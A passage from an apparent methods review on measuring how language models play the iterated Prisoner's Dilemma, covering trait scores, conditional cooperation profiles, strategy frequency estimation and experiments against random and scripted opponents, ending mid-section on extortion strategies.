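Forgiveness is the hardest of the five to count. Fontana and colleagues compare the defections a player forgives with its penalties, the times it kept defecting after the opponent returned to cooperation. The table uses a simple version, counting how often the player cooperates in the round after the opponent returns to cooperation. The opponent in the example returned to cooperation in rounds 3 and 7, and the model cooperated in rounds 4 and 8, so it scores 2/2. But the opponent defected three times, and if each defection counts as a separate chance to forgive, the score is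 2/3. Researchers who report a forgiveness score should publish their counting code, because a one-sentence definition does not settle such cases.

The other traits have limitations too. Niceness is binary, so a player that defects once in round 99 after 98 rounds of mutual cooperation gets the same 0 as one that always defects. It also depends on the opponent, since a hostile opponent will usually defect before the player does. Emulation counts both answering defection with defection and answering cooperation with cooperation, so a player can score well without copying the opponent. Always Cooperate would score 6/9 in the example because the opponent cooperated in six of the first nine rounds.

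### The conditional cooperation profile

Another way to describe a player is by how often it cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used this method to compare models that had played in tournaments against standard strategies and each other. Their "strategic fingerprint" consists of four probabilities, P(C|CC), P(C|CD), P(C|DC) and P(C|DD). The player's own previous move comes first in each pair, so P(C|CD) is the probability that it cooperates after it cooperated and the opponent defected. They estimated each probability by dividing the number of times the player cooperated after an outcome by the number of times that outcome occurred.

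| Player | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the example | 4/4 | 0/2 | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| Opponent in the example | 2/4 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim Trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Cooperate | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Always Defect | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The dashes mark outcomes that a strategy never reaches if it makes no errors. Always Cooperate, for example, never defects, so none of its moves follow a defection of its own.

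The profile distinguishes between strategies that cannot be distinguished by cooperation rate alone. Of the strategies in the table, only Tit for Tat matches the model's four fractions.

We can also recover the cooperation rate from the profile. The model cooperated seven times: in its opening move, four times after CC and twice after DC. Apart from the opening move, the rate is an average of the profile, weighted by how often each outcome occurred. Those weights depend heavily on the opponent. In a ten-round game, Tit for Tat cooperates once with Always Defect and ten times with Always Cooperate, although it follows the same rule against both.

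The profile leaves out the opening move, so Tit for Tat and Suspicious Tit for Tat share a profile. It also leaves out everything before the previous round. Suppose a model tests its partner by defecting after every four rounds of mutual cooperation. If the partner always cooperates, the model cooperates after CC three times out of four. A model that defects at random a quarter of the time after mutual cooperation would have the same P(C|CC) of 0.75, so this measure can't distinguish planned defection from random defection.

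Pooling games creates a similar ambiguity. Payne and Alloui-Cros added up the counts over a whole tournament. A pooled P(C|DC) of 0.5 could mean that a model chooses roughly at random whenever it has exploited its opponent, or that it plays Tit for Tat with some opponents and Grim Trigger with others. To tell these apart, the researcher has to analyse each game as a whole.

### Strategy frequency estimation

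Experimental economists developed strategy frequency estimation to identify the strategies people use in repeated games. The analyst lists candidate strategies, measures how well each one fits the moves in each game, and estimates how common each strategy is. *stratEst* (Dvorak, 2023) describes a free software package that does this.

The analyst first writes each candidate strategy as an exact rule. In Dvorak's package, for example, Tit for Tat consists of a cooperating state, a defecting state and the conditions for moving between them. The analyst then compares the moves the rule prescribes with the player's actual moves.

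Hardly any player follows a rule perfectly, so the method allows for errors, which economists call trembles. Let ε be the probability that a player makes the opposite move to the one its strategy prescribes. If a strategy matches the record in M rounds and fails to match it in E rounds, the probability that a player using this strategy would have produced the record is

(1 − ε)^M × ε^E.

This is the strategy's likelihood. The table gives the results for the ten-round example with an error rate of 10%.

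| Strategy | Matches | Mismatches | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 10 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Always Cooperate | 7 | 3 | 0.0005 |
| Grim Trigger | 5 | 5 | 0.000006 |
| Always Defect | 3 | 7 | 0.00000007 |

Even Tit for Tat has a likelihood well below 1, because a player that errs 10% of the time gets through ten rounds without an error only about a third of the time. The analyst therefore compares the strategies' likelihoods with each other. Each additional mismatch divides a strategy's likelihood by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so Tit for Tat, with three fewer mismatches, is 9³ = 729 times as likely as Always Cooperate to have produced this record. With an error rate of 30%, it would be only about 13 times as likely, so the analyst needs more rounds to distinguish the strategies when the player errs more often.

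When a strategy's next move depends on its own last move, as it does in Win-Stay Lose-Shift, there are two ways to count how often it matches the model. One is to work out each move from what the model and the opponent actually did in the round before, as Dvorak's package does. Win-Stay Lose-Shift then matches seven of the model's ten moves. The other is to let the strategy play its own game from the start against the opponent's recorded moves. Its moves soon diverge from the model's, and it matches only four. At a 10% error rate, the two counts give likelihoods that differ by a factor of 729. The four strategies in the table get the same counts either way.

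#### Estimating shares over many games

With many games, the analyst estimates a share φ for each strategy. The shares can't be negative and must add up to one. The likelihood of a game is the average of the strategies' likelihoods, weighted by their shares. The analyst looks for the shares and the error rate that make all the games together as likely as possible, which means maximising

Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ φₖ (1 − ε)^Mᵢₖ ε^Eᵢₖ ],

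where i runs over the games and k over the strategies. Statisticians call this a finite mixture model.

Suppose a model plays 100 games against the opponent's moves in the example. In 60 of them it plays exactly as it did above, and in the other 40 it cooperates in every round. The only candidates are Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate, and the error rate stays at 10%. The software might start by giving each strategy a share of one half. It then calculates the probability that each game came from Tit for Tat, which is 729/730 for each of the 60 games and 1/730 for each of the other 40. The average of these probabilities, just under 0.6, becomes the new share for Tit for Tat. The software repeats the calculation with the new shares until they stop changing. In this case they settle almost at once, at 60% for Tit for Tat and 40% for Always Cooperate.

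Dvorak demonstrates his package on a well-known experiment in which people played repeated games with different payoffs and continuation probabilities. In one version, T was 50, R was 32, P was 25 and S was 12, and each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another. By the formula for Grim Trigger, players can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least (50 − 32)/(50 − 25) = 0.72, so they could not sustain it here. Given six candidate strategies, the method estimated shares of 92% for Always Defect and 8% for Tit for Tat, with an error rate of 6%.

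These shares describe a population in which each person is assumed to stick to one strategy. A language model that plays 100 games with the same prompt is more like one person playing 100 times. If the analyst treats each game as a separate participant, a 60% share for Tit for Tat means the model plays that way in about 60% of its games.

#### How far to trust the estimates

Researchers usually have no independent record of which strategy a player was using. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had people specify their strategies, then tested whether statistical methods could recover those strategies from the moves. The methods did so fairly well. Most people had chosen Always Defect, Tit for Tat or Grim Trigger, which helps because any sensible list of candidate strategies includes all three.

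Language models may not use the same strategies as people, and the method can only choose from the list it is given. If we remove Tit for Tat from the list in our example and keep the error rate at 10%, the probability that the record came from Always Cooperate rises to about 99%. The results would then count a model that retaliated after every defection as an unconditional cooperator. If the software also estimates the error rate, the estimate would rise to 30% to account for the three unexplained defections, which gives some warning of the mistake. Papers that report strategy shares should therefore report the error rate next to them.

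The choice of opponent also limits what the method can recover. If the opponent never defects, then Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger and Always Cooperate have equal likelihoods, and any division of their combined share fits the data equally well. To find such problems before paying for model calls, researchers can write programs that follow known strategies with some errors, run them against the planned opponents, and check whether the method returns the right shares.

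The standard method also assumes that all players make errors at the same rate. Bland (2020), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, relaxed this assumption and compared 60 plausible versions of the statistical model. The version he selected lets the distribution of error rates differ between strategies. When language models are compared, one may follow its rule almost perfectly while another often misreads the history. A single error rate estimated from their pooled games will overstate the first model's errors and understate the second's.

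Fontana and colleagues also used strategy frequency estimation, but their results need to be read differently. They scored each strategy between 0 and 1 in each game and averaged the scores over all the games. They write that the scores need not add up to one because the method is a mixture approach. This is puzzling, because the shares in a standard mixture must add up to one. Averaging doesn't explain it either, because the standard method, applied to a single game, gives the best-fitting strategy a share of 1 and the others 0, and averages of these shares over the same games still add up to one.

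They don't give a formula for the score, so the reason is uncertain. They may have scored each strategy separately on how closely it resembled the model's moves, which would fit their description of the scores as measures of similarity. Or several strategies may have tied and each received a high score. In either case, a score of 0.6 for Grim Trigger in their results doesn't mean the model played Grim Trigger in 60% of its games. It is safer to use the scores only to see which strategy most closely resembles the model's play.

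### Games, not rounds, as the unit of analysis

A hundred games of 100 rounds produce 10,000 moves, but the moves within a game are not independent, because what happens early in a game affects the rest of it. Suppose a model cooperates throughout half of its games and defects throughout the other half. Its cooperation rate is 0.5. An analyst who treats the rounds as independent will report a 95% margin of error of about ±0.01. But there are only 100 independent results, one for each game, so the correct margin is about ±0.10.

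If ρ is the correlation between any two rounds of an N-round game, the variance of the cooperation rate is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent rounds. With 100 rounds per game and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 10.9, so 10,000 rounds from 100 games carry about as much information as 920 independent rounds. Fontana and colleagues correctly calculated their confidence intervals from their 100 games rather than from the individual rounds.

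The block bootstrap is a simple way to account for this structure. The analyst draws 100 games at random from the 100 played, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the measure from those games and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the measure is. Dvorak resamples all of a participant's choices together, and recommends this method for statistical tests because his package's faster default can understate the uncertainty when a share is close to 0 or 1. In his example, 90% of the resampled estimates for Always Defect fell between 85% and 98%.

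When two language models play each other, the game they share is still one unit, because each model's moves depend on the other's.

#### Rare outcomes

Some parts of a conditional cooperation profile may rest on very little data. In the example, mutual defection occurred only once, and the model defected in the next round. That gives a P(C|DD) of 0, but a model that cooperates 95% of the time after mutual defection would produce the same result one time in twenty.

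Long experiments don't necessarily solve the problem, because a player's own habits determine which outcomes it meets. In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, each round had a 75% chance of being the last. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had two copies in each of the first two phases and none after that. Each copy played 23 matches per phase, and matches lasted an average of a third of a round beyond the first. The model's profile is therefore based on about 31 decisions made after the first round. It cooperated in 95.7% of its moves, so we would expect only one or two of those decisions to follow its own defection. Its P(C|DC) and P(C|DD), which depend on those one or two decisions, are close to guesswork. Publishing the counts, as in "2/2" rather than "1.0", would show readers how little data is behind each estimate.

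A trait score for several games depends on how the games are combined. If a model reacts to the only provocation in one game and ignores all nine in another, its two retaliatory scores average (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, but it reacted to only one provocation in ten. The first figure gives each game equal weight and the second gives each provocation equal weight. Either can be reasonable if the researcher says which one was used. Games without any provocation have no retaliatory score, so an average over "all games" may cover only a few of them.

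#### What a random player would score

A player that tosses a coin in every round scores 0.5 on average for retaliation, troublemaking and emulation, so a retaliatory score of 0.5 does not by itself show a moderate tendency to retaliate. Fontana and colleagues therefore calculated the five traits for a random player facing the same opponents and reported its scores beside those of the models.

The baseline is less obvious for niceness. If two coin-tossing players meet, the first defection is equally likely to come from one player, the other, or both in the same round. A coin-tosser's niceness is therefore 2/3 if a simultaneous first defection counts as nice and 1/3 if it does not. Against an opponent that defects in only 10% of rounds, it falls to 0.18 or 0.09, respectively. Whether a niceness score of 0.6 is impressive can therefore depend on the opponent.

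A coin-tosser is also a poor baseline for a model that cooperates 70% of the time. A fairer comparison is a random player with the same cooperation rate, which would have retaliatory and troublemaking scores of 0.3, whereas the model in our example scored 1 and 0. We can also keep the model's seven cooperative moves and three defections but shuffle their order. Only one of the 120 possible orders matches Tit for Tat in every round, so a model that placed its three defections at random would have less than a 1% chance of playing exactly as Tit for Tat does.

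Shuffling works only if the opponent's moves don't depend on the model's. Tit for Tat would have replied differently to a different order, so the shuffled games could not have taken place. With responsive opponents, the researcher has to run the random player through the whole experiment and score the games it plays.

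## Random opponents with a set rate of defection

The simplest way to vary an opponent's hostility is to have it cooperate with a fixed probability α in every round, whatever the model does. The opponent plays Always Defect at α = 0, cooperates or defects with equal probability at α = 0.5, and plays Always Cooperate at α = 1. Only α changes, so an experimenter can plot a model's cooperation rate against it as a single curve.

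### What cooperation costs

Cooperating earns 3α points per round on average and defecting earns 1 + 4α, so defecting is better by 1 + α, as in a single-round game. This opponent never reacts to earlier moves, so the advantage holds in every round. The table gives the expected points over 100 rounds.

| α | Always cooperating | Always defecting | Lost by cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
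| 0.4 | 120 | 260 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 210 | 380 | 170 |
| 0.9 | 270 | 460 | 190 |
| 1 | 300 | 500 | 200 |

A model that cooperates in a share c of the 100 rounds can expect 100 × [1 + 4α − c(1 + α)] points.

Cooperating therefore never maximises a model's payoff against this kind of opponent. A model that cooperates may be following a norm, such as treating others as they treat it. It may also have wrongly predicted that the opponent would respond to its moves, or made an error about the rules or the record.

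The slope of the curve helps to separate these explanations. On average, a player that cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 + α points and gives the opponent 4 − α more. A player that cared only about its own points and sometimes slipped would therefore have no reason to slip more often with friendlier opponents. Generosity alone also predicts less cooperation as α rises, because the player gives up more and the opponent gains less. For example, a player that valued each of the opponent's points at half of one of its own would cooperate only when α was below two thirds. If a model cooperates more as α rises, reciprocity or a belief in a responsive opponent is a better explanation than generosity.

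### Three models across the range of hostility

Fontana and colleagues ran this experiment on the 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds at each setting of α, with the ten most recent rounds in the prompt. All three cooperated more as α rose, but their curves had different shapes.

| Model | Hostile opponents | Friendlier opponents | Full cooperator (α = 1) |
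|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Almost no cooperation up to α = 0.4 | Steep rise, centred between 0.6 and 0.7 | High cooperation |
| Llama 3 | Below 30% | Still below 30% | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20–40% below α = 0.5 | Gradual rise | High, but short of full cooperation |

GPT-3.5 cooperated about 20% of the time even against Always Defect. Neither reciprocity nor a belief in a responsive opponent explains this well, because the opponent still hasn't cooperated after a few dozen rounds. Some of the cooperation may be noise from the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Fontana and colleagues set it to 0.7. A model with a 20% chance of choosing "Cooperate" and an 80% chance of choosing "Defect" at a temperature of 1 would choose "Cooperate" about 12% of the time at 0.7 and almost never at 0.1.

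Fontana and colleagues checked for this by running ten games per setting at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. They could do so only for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, because the service they used had withdrawn Llama 2. For each model, the curves at different temperatures had correlations between 0.97 and 1. These correlations do not rule out large differences between the curves, since two rising curves can correlate perfectly even if one lies 20 points above the other. GPT-3.5's curve went from nearly a straight line at the high temperature to an S-curve at the low one, so its gradual response to hostility was partly a product of the temperature.

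By strategy score, all three models are closest to Grim Trigger against hostile opponents. Above α = 0.6, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are closest to Always Cooperate, while Llama 3 remains closest to Grim Trigger. No other strategy scored close to these two. But even the closest match can be poor. Against an opponent with α = 0.3, Grim Trigger cooperates on average in between one and two rounds out of 100, whereas GPT-3.5 cooperated in at least 20.

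On the five traits, all three models looked hostile at low α, retaliating often, seldom forgiving and often defecting without provocation. GPT-3.5 was the most moderate. Above α = 0.5, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more forgiving and less troublemaking, but Llama 3 changed little until α reached 1. All three scored as nice at every setting. No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at the same setting, the combination that made Tit for Tat successful.

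### Was Llama 3 exploiting its opponents?

Fontana and colleagues call Llama 3's play exploitative unless the opponent always cooperates. Of the three models, it came closest to the payoff-maximising reply for most values of α. But an opponent that always cooperates is the safest to exploit, and Llama 3 cooperated with it almost every time. When the opponent cooperated 90% of the time (α = 0.9), Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time, which implies an expected score above 400 points. Its nearly full cooperation at α = 1 implies only about 300. Llama 3 therefore did worse against the more cooperative opponent, which is hard to reconcile with calling its play exploitative.

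Grim Trigger explains the jump without any intention to exploit, because it never defects first. It cooperates up to and including the round in which the opponent first defects, and then defects in every later round. On average it cooperates for 1/(1 − α) rounds, which is 1.7 rounds at α = 0.4, 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. At α = 1 the opponent never defects, so Grim Trigger cooperates in all 100 rounds. Its cooperation rate therefore stays at or below 10% up to α = 0.9 and then jumps to 100%, much as Llama 3's did.

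Llama 3 cannot have been playing Grim Trigger exactly, because it saw only the last ten rounds. If it had defected whenever those rounds included a defection by the opponent, and cooperated otherwise, it would have cooperated in about 38% of rounds at α = 0.9. Ten rounds in a row contain no defection about 35% of the time, and the chance is higher in the early rounds, when there are fewer moves to inspect. Its actual cooperation rate was below 30%, so it must sometimes have defected when every visible move by the opponent was cooperative. It may have been continuing its own recent defections, which the record also showed.

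### Grim Trigger or Always Defect?

Grim Trigger plays almost identically to Always Defect against a hostile opponent. At α = 0.4, the opponent defects in the first round in 60% of games. In those games, the two strategies differ only in their opening move, and both defect for the remaining 99 rounds. The label "Grim Trigger" at low α therefore means little more than that the model opened by cooperating and soon stopped.

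Fontana and colleagues nevertheless use the distinction to argue that the models are more cooperative than people, who tend towards Always Defect in unfavourable conditions. At α = 0.4, that difference depends on fewer than two moves in a hundred. The problem is worse at α = 0, because Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger both cooperate once and then defect for the rest of the game, which makes their records identical.

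More games alone can establish that a model opens with cooperation, but not whether it would have kept cooperating with a partner that gave it a reason to. To find that out, the experimenter needs settings such as α = 0.8 or 0.9, where a few rounds of mutual cooperation usually come before the first defection.

### Niceness and troublemaking against a random opponent

Hostile opponents make niceness easy to score, because they usually defect first. Suppose a model defects without provocation with probability d in each round until one side has defected. If we do not count a simultaneous first defection as nice, its chance of being scored as nice in a long game is

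(1 − d)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − d)α].

For a model with d = 0.1, this is 0.88 at α = 0.2, 0.64 at α = 0.8 and 0.47 at α = 0.9. At α = 1 the opponent never defects, so the model has to cooperate in every round, and its chance of doing so over 100 rounds is about 1 in 40,000. The model's tendency to defect first is the same in all four cases.

High niceness scores at low α are thus weak evidence that a player is cooperative. Scores at α = 1 are much stronger evidence. GPT-3.5 had the lowest niceness of the three models, but it still scored above 0.5 against the full cooperator, which means that it never defected in more than half of its games. A player with a constant chance of defecting in each round would need to keep that chance below 0.7% to match this. GPT-3.5 did not reach full cooperation on average, so its average cooperation rate combines games of complete cooperation with games in which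 it defected.

Troublemaking has the opposite bias. It counts every defection that follows a cooperative move by the opponent, even if the opponent had defected two rounds earlier. A Grim Trigger player never defects first, but once its opponent has defected, it defects for the rest of the game, even after cooperative moves. At α = 0.7, this gives it a troublemaking score of about 0.95. Llama 3 could be both nice and troublemaking for the same reason, and its high troublemaking score is better read as a failure to forgive than as a tendency to defect first.

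The retaliatory score of such a player is also based on very little data. Once the player has stopped cooperating, its opponent's defections no longer count as provocations, so each game contains only one or two provocations.

### Norm, mistaken belief or error?

Nobody told the three models that the opponent was random, so they had to judge from the record whether their moves affected the opponent's. At α = 1, a model that has cooperated so far has seen only mutual cooperation, as it would have against Tit for Tat or Grim Trigger. It can find out which opponent it faces only by defecting once as a test.

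A single trial defection would lose 1 point against Tit for Tat. Against Always Cooperate, it could lead to 2 extra points in every remaining round. Against Grim Trigger, it would lose 2 points in every remaining round. A cautious player that considers Grim Trigger a serious possibility could reasonably keep cooperating. Llama 3's cooperation at α = 1 may therefore have been sensible given the opponents it could not rule out, even though it was not the best reply to its actual opponent.

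This defence is weaker for Llama 2 at α = 0.8. Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger never defect after an unbroken run of mutual cooperation, so the opponent's first defection, which comes in round 5 on average, rules out both. Llama 2 might still have taken the opponent for a reciprocator that sometimes defects by mistake. A player that always cooperates never gets the evidence to correct this belief, because it never sees how the opponent responds to defection.

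*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* provides more direct evidence on beliefs. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model whose internal calculations are open to inspection. It played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents, including Always Cooperate, Always Defect and a coin-tosser. The researchers cut off its written reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the type of opponent and one about its next move. They then recorded the probability the model gave each answer.

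The table gives the average probabilities at the end of the reasoning.

| Opponent and measure | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate: correct type | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Always Cooperate: defect | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. We would expect this from a player that cooperates while it thinks the opponent might retaliate and stops once it concludes that the opponent won't. Mistaken or uncertain beliefs about retaliation explain most of this model's early cooperation with an opponent that always cooperates, and there is no sign of a norm against exploiting such an opponent.

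Llama 3 did the reverse at α = 1, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The DeepSeek model reasoned before it chose, whereas Fontana and colleagues asked for the action first. The DeepSeek model's probability of defecting against Always Cooperate was only 0.27 when the researchers asked before any reasoning, compared with 0.83 when they asked afterwards. The DeepSeek prompt also described the other player as "a fixed opponent", which a model could interpret as meaning that the opponent does not adapt. It also gave a 70% chance of another round (the "good chance" of the main text), whereas Fontana and colleagues announced 100 rounds.

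A model's moves can be a poor guide to what it believes about its opponent. By the end of its reasoning, the DeepSeek model correctly identified the coin-tosser only 26% of the time, yet the probability it gave to defecting averaged 0.87. It defected when it was unsure, which happens to be the best reply to a random opponent.

Announcing the last round is another way to test the belief explanation, because even a player that is sure its opponent responds to its moves has no strategic reason to cooperate in that round. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, had five models play one another in games of exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round, including the last. Fear of retaliation cannot explain their cooperation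 in the last round, so they were either following a norm or failing to think about the ending. Experimenters who use random opponents and a known end can run the same test by reporting the last round separately.

### Evidence from later models

*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) includes a preliminary study that is the closest to Fontana and colleagues' experiment. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, played 250 games of up to 50 rounds against random opponents with different rates of defection. It defected more against opponents that defected more often, and the curve was roughly S-shaped, like Llama 2's.

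Individual games varied widely around the average. Against an opponent that never defected, Mixtral defected in more than 60% of rounds in some games and hardly at all in others, with the same prompt and a temperature of only 0.1. Chojnacki takes this as a sign that even slight randomness can drastically change a model's strategy. A plausible explanation is that the model repeats early moves once they are in the record, so a small chance difference in the opening rounds can decide the rest of the game. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore plot each game's cooperation rate as well as the average.

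We can calculate how five newer models would treat random opponents from a study by Pal and colleagues, though the study did not use such opponents. Pal and colleagues used the usual payoffs, labelled the options L and R, and asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The answers give each model's conditional cooperation profile without a game. GPT-4o, for instance, always cooperated after mutual cooperation and never after any other outcome, which is Grim Trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after it had cooperated and the other player had defected.

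If c is the chance that a model cooperates in one round, its chance of cooperating in the next is

c[αP(C|CC) + (1 − α)P(C|CD)] + (1 − c)[αP(C|DC) + (1 − α)P(C|DD)].

Starting from each model's opening move and repeating this for 100 rounds gives the following expected cooperation rates.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 67% | 77% | 91% | 100% |
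| GPT-5 | 50% | 61% | 70% | 86% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44% | 68% | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 31% | 33% | 40% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 100% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro show the same kind of jump at α = 1 as Llama 3. The curves for the other three models rise smoothly from a surprisingly high starting point. Claude Sonnet 4 would cooperate in every other round against Always Defect, because it defects after being exploited and cooperates again after mutual defection.

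These calculations assume a model that sees one past round, and a longer record could change them considerably. When Pal and colleagues showed Claude two past rounds, it defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before. The objective also matters. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost always, and the prompt of Fontana and colleagues contains a similar instruction. The table is therefore best used as a set of predictions to test with real games.

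Researchers still test newer models against unresponsive opponents, but at fewer levels of hostility. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 play ten-round games against Always Defect, a player that tosses a coin for each move, Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat. The first three correspond to α = 0, 0.5 and 1. These values are too far apart to locate a turning point like Llama 2's, or to distinguish a model that changes at 0.6 from one that changes only at 1. Ye and colleagues also gave the models personas, and their games don't provide a reliable baseline because rewording the same persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 percentage points on average across the four opponents.

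Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models against opponents including Always Cooperate and Always Defect. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool games against other models with games against fixed strategies, so a rate of 71.5% could come from a model that cooperates however often its opponent defects, or from one that cooperates much less as its opponent defects more.

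### Getting more from a random opponent

The main strength of this design is that chance decides when the opponent defects. As in a randomised trial, an experimenter can compare the model's next move after a cooperation with its next move after a defection, and attribute the difference to what the opponent did. This is much harder with Tit for Tat, because its defections always follow the model's own. The comparison should hold the model's last move constant. Otherwise a Grim Trigger player, which defects for most of the game whatever its opponent does, will seem not to respond to its opponent at all.

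For such a player, many short games are more informative than a few long ones. At α = 0.4, it cooperates in only about 170 of the 10,000 rounds in a hundred long games, and only those rounds can show how it responds to the first defection it meets. Some long games are still necessary, because GPT-3.5 took dozens of rounds to settle into a stable pattern against Always Defect. At either length, using the same random sequences for every model keeps any model from getting more cooperative opponents by luck.

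To test whether the model mistakenly believes that the other player responds to its moves, the experimenter can run a second version whose prompt states that the other player's moves were fixed before the game began. If cooperation falls, the model had probably been cooperating because it expected a response. If cooperation does not fall, either a norm or an error could still explain it, and the harmony game that de Melo and colleagues used can help to separate the two. A model that merely copies its partner will produce a rising curve in that game too.

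## Scripted opponents that reciprocate, extort or change course

Cooperating can raise a model's own score against a script that responds to its moves, but never against a random opponent. In a long game against Tit for Tat, constant cooperation earns 3 points a round, alternating moves earn 2.5 and constant defection earns just over 1. A self-interested player that knew its opponent's rule would therefore cooperate until the last round.

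Cooperation with Tit for Tat is therefore weak evidence of goodwill. Steady defection is more informative because it gives up about two points a round, but the model may just not have worked out the opponent's rule. The best replies in the table are for long games and ignore the last round.

| Script | What it tests | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | Whether the model keeps up cooperation that pays | Cooperate |
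| Suspicious Tit for Tat | Whether it overlooks an opening defection when that pays | Cooperate |
| One defection, then constant cooperation | Whether it forgives when forgiving loses points | Defect |
| Extortion | Whether it accepts an unequal deal that still pays | Cooperate |
| Generosity | Whether it exploits a lenient partner | Cooperate |
| Change of strategy in mid-game | How quickly it adapts | Depends on the new strategy |

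Affonso gives two reasons for using fixed scripts: every model faces the same opponent, and the scripts provide known reference points for describing the models' play. A responsive script applies the same rule to every model, but its moves depend on what the model has done. If a model that otherwise plays Tit for Tat makes one stray defection against Tit for Tat, the two players take turns defecting from then on, and the model's cooperation rate for the rest of the game falls to one half. Small early differences between models can therefore become large differences in their averages.

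### One defection, then cooperation

Akata and colleagues programmed an opponent to defect in round 1 and cooperate in the other nine rounds. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in every round after that. With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, it scored 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have scored by cooperating throughout.

This opponent never retaliates, so a model that forgives it scores 2 points a round less than one that keeps defecting. A resentful model and one that only maximises points would both defect from round 2 onward, and the test can't distinguish them. Suspicious Tit for Tat would have been a better choice. It also opens with a defection, but it retaliates, so a model that never cooperates after round 1 would score 50 against it, while one that forgives would still score 72.

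Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "particularly unforgiving and selfish", but their results support "unforgiving" better than "selfish". Against an opponent that always cooperates, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and scored 80 points, when it could have scored 100 by defecting. Its play looks like Grim Trigger, a strategy that never defects first.

Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, cooperated in every round with every opponent, which earned them nothing against Always Defect. This may not have been generosity, because a model that always answered with the same letter would have produced the same results. The researchers tested other labels only for GPT-4, which still refused to forgive under nearly all the changes of wording. Both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds in all but two versions, both of which counted the payoffs in coins. In Fontana and colleagues'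 games, Llama 2 did learn to defect against Always Defect.

Two additions to the prompt changed GPT-4's play. With advance notice that the other player would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round and scored 95 points. Without that information, it had cooperated with a player that always cooperated, possibly because it was unsure whether that player would retaliate.

The second addition was a statement that the other player can sometimes make mistakes. In the preprint of the study, Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 then resumed cooperating in round 3. If it kept cooperating to the end, it scored 74 points, 16 fewer than without the statement. People also forgive more readily when they know that others make mistakes, and forgiving an accidental defection raises a player's score if the other player reciprocates. But GPT-4 may simply have responded to the statement as a cue to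 forgive. One could test this by making the same statement about an opponent that defects in every round. A model that is inferring whether a defection was accidental should soon stop cooperating, because ten defections in a row are not a mistake.

Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play against people. Each participant played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and was told that the other player might be a person or an artificial agent. One group faced GPT-4 with the ordinary prompt. The other faced a version that had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own, which the researchers call social chain-of-thought. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common with this version (p = 0.01). Participants' average scores did not differ between the groups, and the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Participants were also more likely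 to guess that the predicting version was human when asked after both this game and a second one.

Newer models have long since replaced all the ones tested here, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to a single defection. They still matter for experimental design, because the researchers changed GPT-4's play by adding one sentence about the opponent or by asking for a prediction.

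### Extortion and generosity

Some strategies control how the two players' scores relate to each other. Tit for Tat, for example, never finishes ahead of its partner or more than 5 points behind, so over a long game the two average scores are nearly equal, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player can also enforce an unequal relation. With an extortion strategy, the player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of the partner's gain over it. The strategy uses only the outcome of the previous round.

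In the following example, the extorter's gain over mutual defection is three times the partner's. Mutual defection earns each player 1 point per round under the usual payoffs, so the strategy is designed to make X − 1 = 3(Y − 1), where X is the extorter's average score per round and Y is the partner's. The table shows how likely the extorter is to cooperate after each outcome.

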